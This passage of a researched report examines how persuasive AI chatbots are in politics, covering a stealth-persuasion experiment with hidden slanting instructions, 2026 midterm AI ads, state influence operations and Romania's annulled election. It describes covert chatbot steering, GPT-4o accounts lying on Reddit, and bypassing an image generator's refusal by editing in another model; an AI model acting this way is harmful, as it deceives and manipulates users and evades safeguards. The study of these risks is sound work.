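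The choice of UBI as the subject favoured the persuader, because few Americans have firm opinions about it, and jobs and money come up in conversation more often than abortion or immigration. An AI company might also want to promote UBI, since a non-profit chaired by Sam Altman has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
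|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes to UBI | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in an imagined vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Increase in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |

One overt conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion. The stealth effect is also uncertain, with a margin of error that runs from zero to 0.069 standard deviations. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected no effect and no sign that one was building up.

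### Why rarity is only part of the explanation

The chatbot raised UBI in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the stealth group had never seen it mentioned. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% had seen at least one mention.

Missed opportunities explain only a factor of about two in the tenfold gap. The 0.034 SD figure is an intent-to-treat effect, so it includes people the chatbot never reached. Among those who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side at least once by 51 percentage points. Assuming the instruction had no effect on anyone else, dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 SD on the people who heard an argument because of the instruction. The remaining factor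 of about five arises because these people moved only about a fifth as far as those who had the overt conversation.

One likely reason is that the stealth conversations said so little about UBI. In a typical one, the sentences that named it came to 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical overt conversation. A passing remark in an answer about something else has little room for the many facts that seem to make chatbots persuasive in experiments.

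The effect may also have faded between remarks. About a quarter of the respondents had a conversation that offered an opening to bring up UBI in the 24 hours before they took the final survey. The hidden instruction had an effect of 0.099 SD in that group, compared with 0.059 SD among people who had an opening in the previous week. Velez and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the results, and people who discuss money with a chatbot on a given day may differ from others, so the evidence is only suggestive. But it fits the rapid fading in the single-conversation studies, and fading would explain why eight weeks of remarks did not have a larger effect.

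Velez and colleagues also found that people whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard more than twice as many arguments for the assigned side but changed their views no more. This is weak evidence about the effect of hearing ten or twenty such arguments, because even the group with the most openings heard fewer than two on average, compared with 0.8 in the group with the fewest.

The hidden instruction itself was probably not the reason the stealth effect on UBI was so small. In a pilot before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid the participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, a hidden instruction told the chatbot to argue that social media is good for mental health and to look for sources that supported this. The others got a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 SD, about five times the effect on UBI. The difference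 was 0.10 SD three weeks later and too small to detect after nine weeks.

The pilot makes this result less reassuring. Concealed persuasion had little effect when the chatbot had to steer the conversation to the subject, but noticeably more when the subject was already under discussion. An owner who wanted to influence a vote on UBI would have to wait a long time for most users to mention it, unless the vote itself prompted them to ask.

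### What users noticed

Even these occasional remarks changed how people saw the chatbot. Compared with people whose chatbot had no hidden instruction, the stealth group found theirs more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The differences were small, between 0.11 and 0.13 SD, but each was more than three times the change in their views on UBI.

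These participants did not use the chatbot noticeably less during the experiment, or report trusting it less. But Velez and colleagues paid them $4 for every week in which they had at least ten conversations, which gave them a reason to keep using it that ordinary customers would not have.

A company that made its chatbot argue more forcefully would probably put off more users. Velez and colleagues took 437 messages that had led the chatbot to mention UBI and generated a new reply to each under the overt instruction. They then scored both sets of replies with a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. The original stealth replies scored 0.41 SD higher.

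In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects, from baseball to sinus treatments. The change was obvious to users, and the *New York Times* ran an opinion piece about it the same month. The episode shows that a few lines of text can alter what a chatbot tells a very large number of people, and that crude steering attracts attention quickly. It is poor evidence that people would catch subtle steering, because we hear only about the attempts that somebody noticed.

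Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could detect even subtle steering by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers become more political. This should work for a sudden change in a chatbot's instructions, but less well for a slant that was there from the start or for the small changes in order and wording that Giannouris and colleagues found in chatbots' summaries.

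### Limits in both directions

The experiment may overstate how much stealth persuasion could change opinions on more familiar issues. People have firmer views on abortion or a presidential candidate, and they seldom raise such subjects with chatbots. Abortion accounted for 0.04% of conversations and immigration for 0.3%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems and 4.5% for everyday questions about money and work. Unlike most people, the participants were also paid to talk to a chatbot ten times a week and steered towards economic topics when they didn't bring them up.

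Other features of the experiment probably made the effect smaller than a determined company could achieve:

- Velez and colleagues kept the chatbot restrained so that it would not arouse suspicion, and relied on written instructions. A company could also train the model itself to persuade.
- The participants had used the chatbot for only about four weeks before the persuasion began.
- They knew that they were in a study and that they might see persuasive material, which may have put them on guard.
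- The chatbot pushed a single policy. A company that wanted to move users to the left or right in general would find openings in far more conversations, although auditors would have more chances to notice.

The sample was unusual too. Fewer than one in a thousand people invited took part, and 52% of participants were registered Democrats, compared with 39% of all registered voters in the three states. Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks after the first, but dropped it because the stealth effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how long the effect of the overt conversation lasted.

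They conclude that a company would need overt persuasion to have a meaningful effect, which would be easier to regulate and more likely to annoy customers. The evidence supports this for subjects that users rarely mention. But the pilot suggests that a company could achieve something in between on subjects that users bring up themselves, so it matters how often people ask chatbots about politics.

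### How often people ask chatbots about politics

The most detailed records come from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations from one week in late September, and its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives figures for Election Day. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used data that Anthropic released for April and May.

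| Period in 2026 | Kind of conversation | Share of US Claude conversations |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | Mainly about politics or public records | about 0.5% |
| Late September | Touching on politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Late September | About elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Late September | Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Election Day | Touching on politics | about 10% |
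| Election Day | About elections or voting | more than 5% |

In spring, people discussed politics with chatbots about as often as home furnishing, and only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. By Election Day, the share of conversations about elections had risen to roughly ten times its September level. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later, and estimated that a primary raised the share of conversations that were about politics by about 20%.

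Election-related use also rose in 2024, but by less. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024*, election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of the use of Anthropic's products that year and just over 1% in the weeks before the presidential election. Those figures include businesses that build on Claude, so they are not directly comparable with the 2026 figures.

Other chatbots may get more political questions than Claude, which people use heavily for work and homework. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that Jonathan Nagler of New York University analyzed Grok and ChatGPT conversations and found that 5 to 18% of all queries were political. In these queries, users mostly asked for facts, such as the date of an election, and far less often for a judgment.

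The share of conversations about a subject is a poor guide to the number of people who ask about it. It can overstate that number because, as a reader of Free Systems pointed out, one person may start many conversations on the same subject. It can also understate it. If every user had 200 conversations with a chatbot over two months and asked about the election in one of them, only 0.5% of the conversations would be about the election.

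Surveys count people rather than conversations. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 American adults in mid-October. In that survey, 8% said they were using chatbots to find information about the 2026 elections. The share was 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older adults. About half of all adults use chatbots for some purpose.

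*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, reports that 76% of the people who used chatbots for this purpose wanted to know candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. That last group is about 3% of all U.S. adults.

Those 3% may be easier to influence than most voters. Velez and colleagues expect people who discuss politics with a chatbot to be the most politically engaged, with attitudes that are hard to change. That seems right for a presidential race, but less so for a contest the voter knows nothing about. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude for help deciding in low-profile contests, such as judicial elections and ballot measures. These voters have asked for advice and have few other sources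 to compare it with.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude how to vote strategically in the Los Angeles mayoral primary to stop the Republican candidate. Claude linked to voter guides and advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of a member of the city council. This was not manipulative, since the voter had set the goal herself and could check the sources. But if Claude's owner had secretly preferred one of the candidates, her request would have given Claude a ready opportunity to influence her vote.

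### Reach multiplied by effect

As a rough calculation, suppose the 8% of adults in Pew's survey all vote, each has one overt conversation about the same proposal, every chatbot pushes the same way, and support among these voters shifts by the 21 points that Velez and colleagues measured. Support in the whole electorate would then change by 0.08 × 21, or about 1.7 points. A referendum heading for a tie would end at 51.7% to 48.3%.

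The true figure would almost certainly be lower for chatbots as Americans used them in 2026. Most of the 8% wanted facts, and no one had told the chatbots to persuade them. The 21-point shift was on a subject about which few people have firm views, and it was measured immediately after the conversation, before it could fade. The chatbot in the experiment also argued against whatever each person already believed. If a campaign pushed everyone in one direction, many of its conversations would be with people who already agreed. If half of the 8% already agreed and the other half moved by 21 points, the total would change by about 0.8 points.

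Chatbots arguing for opposite sides would reduce the effect further. If 60% of the conversations pushed people one way and 40% the other, the net change would be a fifth of 1.7 points, or about a third of a point.

The same calculation for stealth persuasion starts with a larger audience and a much smaller effect. If half of the electorate used chatbots that all carried the same hidden instruction, and support among those users moved by one point, overall support would move by half a point. Velez and colleagues accept that effects of this size could matter in a close election. But producing one would require all the main companies to act together, on a subject about which people are unusually easy to persuade.

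The cost of persuading people with a chatbot depends on whether the persuader already has an audience. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a campaign would spend $48 to $75 on each voter it persuaded this way. The actual cost may be higher. PsyPost notes that the participants knew they were talking to an AI in a scientific study, which may have made it seem more neutral than a campaign's chatbot would.

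Building an audience for stealth persuasion would cost far more. Velez and colleagues offered each participant up to $32 to keep using their chatbot for eight weeks. If that changed one vote per hundred participants, the payments alone could reach $3,200 per vote. A company whose chatbot already has hundreds of millions of users could add the same instruction for almost nothing, though it would risk losing customers. Owners of popular chatbots therefore have a large advantage over campaigns in stealth persuasion.

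### What could close the gap

Simon and Linch, both writing before these results appeared, expected AI to be less persuasive in the world than in the laboratory. Simon expects bottlenecks such as the difficulty of getting people's attention to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, including for good purposes like helping people quit smoking. Hackenburg and colleagues had also written in their *Science* study that it was unclear whether people would keep up demanding political discussions with an AI if nobody paid them to.

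Linch suspects, however, that the experiments don't show everything the models can do, partly because researchers have to behave ethically. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments by GPT-4o like those on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The model ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers. When researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum, the accounts reached the 98th percentile of real users. They also lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor.

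Linch considers this study unethical but more realistic than most, because real manipulators would lie too. Lying may not explain the whole difference between the two rankings, because they come from different tests. Attention is not a bottleneck on the forum, because everyone who posts an opinion there has asked to hear the other side. So the study supports Linch's suspicion that laboratory experiments underestimate the models, but does not contradict Simon.

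The bottleneck could loosen if people come to rely on AI for more of what they know. Many already see AI-written answers without opening a chatbot. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of American adults see such summaries at least sometimes, almost ten times the share who asked a chatbot about the midterms. A summary is short and the reader can't argue with it, so its effect on any one reader is probably closer to a passing remark's than a conversation's. But it answers a question the reader has just asked, and the reader doesn't have to choose to use AI to see it.

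Longer relationships might also make chatbots more persuasive. In the UBI experiment, the stealth effect was larger among people who trusted the chatbot beforehand (0.060 SD) than among those who didn't (0.021 SD), though the difference could easily be chance. Even the larger effect is a sixth of the effect of one overt conversation. But planning trips with a chatbot for four weeks is a poor proxy for using a companion chatbot for years, which no experiment has tested.

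LSE reports that training models specifically to persuade made them up to 51% more convincing. If the same increase applied to the stealth effect, the effect would rise only from 0.034 to about 0.05 SD. Training would make a larger difference if it also taught the model to find more opportunities to persuade, or to use them better without putting users off.

Biased sources are harder to guard against because an outsider can supply them without the chatbot owner's help. Velez and colleagues cite a *New York Times* article from July 2026 about politicians trying to change what chatbots say about them. A campaign could attempt this by publishing material that chatbots are likely to find and repeat. The material would come up only when a voter asked about the candidate, which would avoid the problem that defeated the hidden instruction. Velez and colleagues say biased sources could have larger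 effects than the ones they found. The influence would also be harder to trace, because the chatbot's answers could change without anyone at the company altering its instructions.

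## Elections and influence campaigns observed since 2023

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey in which about 1,500 experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most serious global risk of the next two years, ahead of extreme weather and war. Countries with about half the world's population were due to hold elections that year. Two days before Slovakia voted in September 2023, a fake recording had spread in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss rigging the election. His party lost by five points. In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's Democratic primary.

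### What reviewers found after 2024

The fakes were far less common than forecasts had suggested. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, counted 16 viral fakes during the UK general election and 11 during the French and European Parliament elections combined. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation fact-checkers identified on its platforms around the year's main elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 election deepfakes and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They thought people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

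Felix Simon and Sacha Altay reviewed this evidence in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025). Like Mercier, they argue that people's demand for falsehoods limits the harm they do more than supply does. They add that most people get their news from familiar sources, and that politicians can mislead the public without AI.

These reviews mostly counted fakes, which is a poor measure of influence because one well-timed recording could matter more than a thousand that nobody believes. But even the best-known fakes are weak evidence of influence. Robert Fico's party had led most polls for months before it won in Slovakia, so the recording isn't needed to explain the result. Biden easily won the New Hampshire primary even though supporters had to write in his name. The reviews also barely cover persuasive conversations, which played almost no part in the 2024 campaigns.

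### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI much more in the elections of 3 November 2026 than in 2024. The best figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising. By early September it had found 164 advertisements made or altered with AI, and just under $80 million had been spent on them (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). By mid-October the count was 220, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). Spending finally reached $187 million, more than 3,000 times the amount spent in the 2024 cycle, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026).

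That increase sounds enormous partly because the 2024 figure was only about $50,000. Spending on all political advertising had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026), so the AI advertisements it identified accounted for less than 3% of the total.

The true share was certainly higher. The Wesleyan researchers found AI advertisements through news reports, disclaimers and signs of AI in the videos they already tracked. But Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclaimer. Michael Franz, who helps to run the project, explained in its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that the researchers catch obvious deepfakes, such as a Republican candidate in Maine holding a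 pile of cash while Barack Obama pats him on the back, but miss subtler uses. A campaign that used AI to improve the lighting or write the script would probably not appear in the count.

The advertisements varied in how much they deceived. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) describes one that the Texas Republican Ken Paxton ran against James Talarico, his Democratic opponent for the Senate. It shows a lifelike Talarico at a desk, rewriting the Book of Genesis so that God is nonbinary. The advertisement placed remarks Talarico had made in an absurd scene, and a notice 20 seconds in disclosed the use of AI. *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) describes another, which had no disclaimer. It showed Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, telling the mayor of New York City, "don't say affordable",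 which she had not said. Most viewers could recognise the Talarico advertisement as caricature, but the Hochul one could have misled them about what she had said.

Republicans and their allies produced most of the advertisements. Walker put their share at more than 80% in October, and Deck put it at 90% after the election. Democrats largely avoided such advertisements and cited the Republican ones as evidence that Republicans could not be trusted, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP’s AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026). An AI advertisement could therefore have gained its sponsor some votes and lost it others.

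Republicans lost heavily, and Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, won his race. Republican strategists said afterwards that campaigns were still learning to use AI and had much left to try (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*). According to Tadepalli, campaigns acknowledged that the AI advertisements had not been very effective. These accounts are useful, but strategists seldom know which advertisement changed a vote. Campaigns also attack the opponents who worry them most, so the most deepfaked candidates may have been the strongest to begin with.

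### Canvassing by chatbot

Some campaigns used chatbots to hold text-message conversations with voters, which is closer to what the laboratory experiments tested. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that imitate a candidate's style, answer questions on topics such as policing and taxes, and talk to thousands of people at once. The bots also record what each voter cares about, which campaigns can use to plan later messages. People in the industry disagreed about whether the bots would transform campaigning or merely add to the annoying texts voters already receive.

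One of the users was Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia. He told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*) that he was "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that someone was listening to them.

According to Tadepalli, one campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and that 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At these rates, a campaign that texts 100,000 people would get replies from 1,700 and have long conversations with between 170 and 340. Velez and colleagues found that overt conversations about universal basic income moved support by 21 percentage points. If the long conversations had as large an effect on votes, the campaign would gain between 36 and 71 votes. It would probably gain far fewer in a contest between well-known candidates, because people are harder to persuade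 about them.

This shows how much a laboratory effect shrinks when it is hard to get people's attention. A cheap method can still be worth using despite a very low response rate. At an assumed five cents a message, 100,000 texts would cost $5,000, or $70 to $140 per vote gained, which is roughly what Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated for traditional methods. But such a method can't transform an election if only a few hundred people in every 100,000 take part.

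Campaigns also tried to influence what chatbots tell voters. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that CampSight, a platform from the left-wing group Run for Something, tracks how language models describe candidates and recommends ways to change those descriptions. The Center for Campaign Innovation, on the right, has published research on which sources the models cite. Its director told *The Atlantic*, "We're campaigning for the AI vote now." Nobody has published an estimate of how many votes this work gained.

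### The missing late swing

Tadepalli makes the most direct argument that AI persuasion had little effect in 2026. If AI messages had changed many minds, voters should have moved late in the campaign towards the party that sent most of them. Polls would have missed part of that movement, so the party would have beaten its polls. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI advertising, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races.

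Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, calculates that Democrats beat their final polling averages by 3.5 points on average. If AI had caused a hidden 10-point swing to the Republicans after those polls, the polls would otherwise have been wrong by 13.5 points, whereas the typical miss since 1998 has been 2.8. This is good evidence against a very large effect. But a hidden one-point swing would require an underlying error of only 4.5 points, which is plausible.

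The argument has no control group, because nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without AI. They lost the national House vote by about 14 points, but the advertisements would still have helped them if they would otherwise have lost by 15.

Much of the advertising also came too early to cause a late swing. Wesleyan's counts imply that campaigns had spent at least 43% of the final total by early September and 73% by mid-October. Any lasting effect of that spending would already have shown up in the final polls. Only about the last $50 million of the more than $7 billion spent on political advertising could have caused movement that the polls missed entirely.

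The direction of the polling error is also poor evidence about persuasion, because polls can be wrong without anyone changing their mind. Pollsters who had underestimated Donald Trump in three elections had adjusted their methods to include more of his supporters. Rothschild (2026), in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, suggests that these adjustments may have contributed to the new error. Morris, who runs a poll, mainly blames the models that pollsters used to guess who would vote. In his September and October polls, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, slightly more than the actual margin of about 14. Compared with that group's answers, Republicans did about one point better than the polls, rather than several points worse. One point is too small to be evidence that AI helped them, but the change shows that the result of Tadepalli's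 test depends on how pollsters guess who will vote.

The polling errors across states don't suggest an effect from advertising of any kind. In late October, 93% of spending on Senate advertisements in Georgia supported the Democrat, and polls there underestimated him by almost 10 points. In Texas, about two-thirds of the spending supported the Republican, but polls still underestimated the Democrat by about 9 points.

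AI-generated advertisements are not conversations, so we can learn little from their failure about the chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. Chatbot canvassing is more relevant, but it reached too few people for any effect to be visible in a national result. Although the midterms are strong evidence that AI did not dominate the election, they are only weak evidence of how persuasive it is when people listen.

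### Influence operations and the Breakout Scale

An influence operation is a coordinated and usually concealed effort to shape opinion in a target population. OpenAI has published reports since 2024 on operations that used ChatGPT, and it often rates their reach on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020 for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Nimmo now leads investigations of this kind at OpenAI. The scale has six categories:

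| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | It stays in one community on one platform |
| 2 | It appears on several platforms without spreading beyond its first audience, or spreads to several communities on one platform |
| 3 | It spreads to several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media repeat its claims |
| 5 | Celebrities or other very prominent people repeat them |
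| 6 | It leads to a change of policy or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

This scale is practical because investigators can apply it without knowing anyone's private opinions. But it measures how far an operation spreads, not whether it persuades people. A newspaper that repeats a false story could move an operation into category four even if no reader believes the story.

OpenAI's first report on influence operations, in May 2024, covered five operations and rated none above category two on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (least impact) to six. Tadepalli notes that many of them used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. According to The Decoder, a Russian operation before Germany's 2025 election had an X account with more than 27,000 followers, but OpenAI considered the operation's overall reach limited.

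The operations of 2026 were more elaborate. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Its website named Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky as experts and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled, 34 were copied from elsewhere, including one on migration whose supposed author was really an Australian professor of food science. ChatGPT wrote the social media posts promoting the site. Most got few views, although related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of category three.

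OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more cases in October. In the first, Iranian operatives invented seven Western journalists, used ChatGPT to write their articles, and submitted the articles to news outlets. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that small and medium-sized outlets around the world ran almost 100 of them. The operatives increased their output after the United States and Iran went to war in 2026, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026).

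By posing as journalists, the people behind this operation could reach newspapers' existing readers, and benefit from some of their trust in the papers, instead of having to build an audience for fake accounts. AI probably helped them write English good enough to satisfy an editor, which used to require skilled staff. The articles' publication proves that the editors were fooled, but not how many people read the articles or changed their minds.

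The second operation ran a fake think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, and relied much more on people. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian operators recruited local researchers, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for and seem to have produced much of the published material. The operators used ChatGPT for other tasks, including creating fake leaked documents, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region.

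### Has anyone seen an AI swarm?

Researchers have documented operations with some features of the swarms that Schroeder and colleagues describe. In 2024 a team at Clemson University found at least 686 accounts on X that had used language models to write more than 130,000 posts, many of them replies supporting Donald Trump and other Republicans. The team called them "digital yard signs" because they displayed support more than they argued for it. In 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University published documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describing a system for building realistic personas and adapting their messages to particular people. The documents showed what the company could or wanted to do, but not that it had changed opinion.

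OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that tried to influence American debates about AI. According to the company's *June 2026 Threat Report*, the operators invented personas of Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. They also asked ChatGPT for code to log in automatically and manage interactions on several platforms. People still gave the instructions and wrote the work reports, so this was an ordinary operation with some automated tasks.

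Tadepalli also mentions that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that an anonymous account repeating a slogan ever changed anyone's mind. Even if that is true, a few hundred accounts could still create synthetic consensus, a false impression that many people hold a view. Nobody has reported measuring whether these accounts had that effect.

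### Romania's annulled presidential election

Of the elections held since 2023, Romania's presidential election was the one most disrupted by suspected manipulation. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a nationalist who opposed military aid to Ukraine, came first in the opening round with 23% of the vote. Most polls had put him below 10%, and he had declared no campaign spending. Elena Lasconi, a liberal, came second and qualified for the run-off, fewer than 3,000 votes ahead of Prime Minister Marcel Ciolacu.

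Georgescu had quickly become popular on TikTok. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and then confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence documents about the campaign. According to the documents, about 25,000 TikTok accounts promoting Georgescu had become very active two weeks before the vote, and almost 800 of them had existed since 2016 but had done very little until then. One donor had paid TikTok users $381,000 in a month. The documents also reported more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election systems and compared the campaign to Russian operations elsewhere, but they gave no public proof that Russia had directed it.

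On 6 December the court unanimously annulled the entire election. The run-off was two days away, and Romanians abroad had already started voting. The judges cited undeclared campaign funding and the opaque use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence in breach of electoral law.

AI's part in this was unclear. The documents mainly described coordinated accounts and paid influencers who didn't label their videos as political advertising, and a campaign could have organised both without AI. The Romanian investigative outlet Snoop later reported that the tax authority had traced one of the TikTok campaigns that helped Georgescu to payments by the National Liberal Party, which was in the governing coalition during the campaign. The party said it had paid for general civic messages, not to promote Georgescu.

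No one measured how many votes the online campaign had changed, either. Georgescu's sudden rise is the sort of late swing that Tadepalli looked for in the United States. Fake activity may have pushed his videos into more people's feeds, but he also had real supporters and appealed to voters who were angry with the governing parties. The swing alone doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

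The annulment had much clearer effects. Iohannis's term was due to end in December, but he stayed on because there was no successor. Many Romanians considered this illegitimate, and he resigned in February 2025 as parliament moved to suspend him. In March the authorities barred Georgescu from the new election, and some of his supporters fought with police in Bucharest. George Simion, another nationalist, won 41% in the first round in May. Ciolacu resigned as prime minister after the governing coalition's candidate failed to reach the run-off. During these months Romania had the largest budget deficit in the European Union, more than 9% of GDP, and needed to agree on how to reduce it, but for part of that time it had only temporary leaders.

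The annulment also made it harder for the losing side to accept the outcome. Georgescu's voters saw the court use largely secret evidence to cancel a result it had confirmed four days earlier. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told European leaders in Munich that the court had acted on "flimsy suspicions". In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said that courts should not annul elections based on classified intelligence alone, because the public can't check it. The commission did not rule on the Romanian case itself.

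Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, won the run-off on 18 May with 54% of the vote. Simion conceded that night, but two days later he asked the court to annul this election too, citing foreign interference and the precedent of December. The court unanimously refused, and Dan took office. The episode was a serious disruption, but also a fair example of democratic resilience. Romanians had not given up on voting, as turnout rose to 65% from 53% in the annulled first round.

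The judges may still have been right. In September 2025 prosecutors charged Georgescu with involvement in a plot against the constitutional order, which he denies, and described a large Russian campaign in his favour. If the court had let a secretly financed candidate become president, the damage might have been worse. But the crisis could have happened without anyone being persuaded, because officials only had to believe that manipulation was extensive enough to make the result unreliable. An operation that provokes such a response belongs in category six of the Breakout Scale, whether or not it changed any votes.

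### What observers can miss

Investigators tend to catch careless operations. A phrase on the Burke Institute's website contained the Slavic word for a traffic light, probably because of bad machine translation, and a linked Telegram channel offered readers a "totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". Operators who avoid such mistakes are less likely to appear in a report, so the known cases probably make influence operations look less competent than they are. Researchers therefore can't estimate the average success rate from a list of failures, though this bias isn't evidence that brilliant secret campaigns exist.

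An AI company sees only what happens on its own systems. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that made its videos with other companies' tools. Operators can also download a capable model and run it on their own computers, where no company monitors its use. Splitting a task between products can defeat safeguards too. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, an American legal institute, asked the image generator Runway for a picture of someone tampering with postal ballots, and Runway replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. They then uploaded the picture to Google's Gemini, which changed the mail to ballots at their request.

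Small effects on votes are even harder to detect. The rough estimates for AI persuasion in a national contest, based on how many Americans ask chatbots about elections, ranged from about a third of a percentage point to 1.7 points, all smaller than the typical polling error of 2.8 points. Researchers can often find a small effect by averaging many contests, but only if the polling errors are largely independent. In 2026 they were not, since Democrats beat their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races.

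Most of the public evidence on how influence operations use chatbots comes from the companies that sell the chatbots. These companies decide what to investigate, which cases to publish and how much detail to include, and outsiders usually can't inspect the conversations. The companies benefit from appearing vigilant and from finding that the abuse they stopped had little effect. Their reports cover misuse by customers, so they would not reveal whether a company had secretly slanted its own chatbot's answers.

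## Deepfakes, doubt and trust: surveys and experiments

Romania's judges annulled an election because they thought manipulation had spoiled it, although nobody had measured how many votes it changed. Doubt about a video can have serious consequences too. At the end of 2018, Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had been out of public view for two months after a stroke when his office released a video of his New Year's address to show that he was recovering. Opponents called it a deepfake, a realistic computer-generated recording of something that never happened. A week later, a group of soldiers attempted a coup. Nobody has shown that the video was fake, but Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, say the allegation helped spur the attempt.

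Deepfakes can do harm even if nobody believes them. If people stop trusting genuine recordings, they lose some of the facts they need to argue about the same thing. They may also come to see their opponents as dupes who can't be reasoned with, which would make losing an election to them harder to accept.

### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by dismissing true evidence as fake once people know that fakes are common. Schiff and colleagues tested whether politicians can gain this advantage. In five experiments in 2021 and 2022, they showed 15,287 Americans real reports of embarrassing remarks by former politicians. In most of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician. Others read an invented statement that called the story false and either stressed how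 hard it had become to know what was true or blamed political opponents.

When participants read about the scandal, false claims that stressed uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 SD, and those that blamed opponents raised it by 0.21 SD. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to about a third. Even people from the other party became slightly less opposed. When participants saw the remark on video, three of four tests found no benefit. In the fourth, run just after the November 2022 elections, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 SD.

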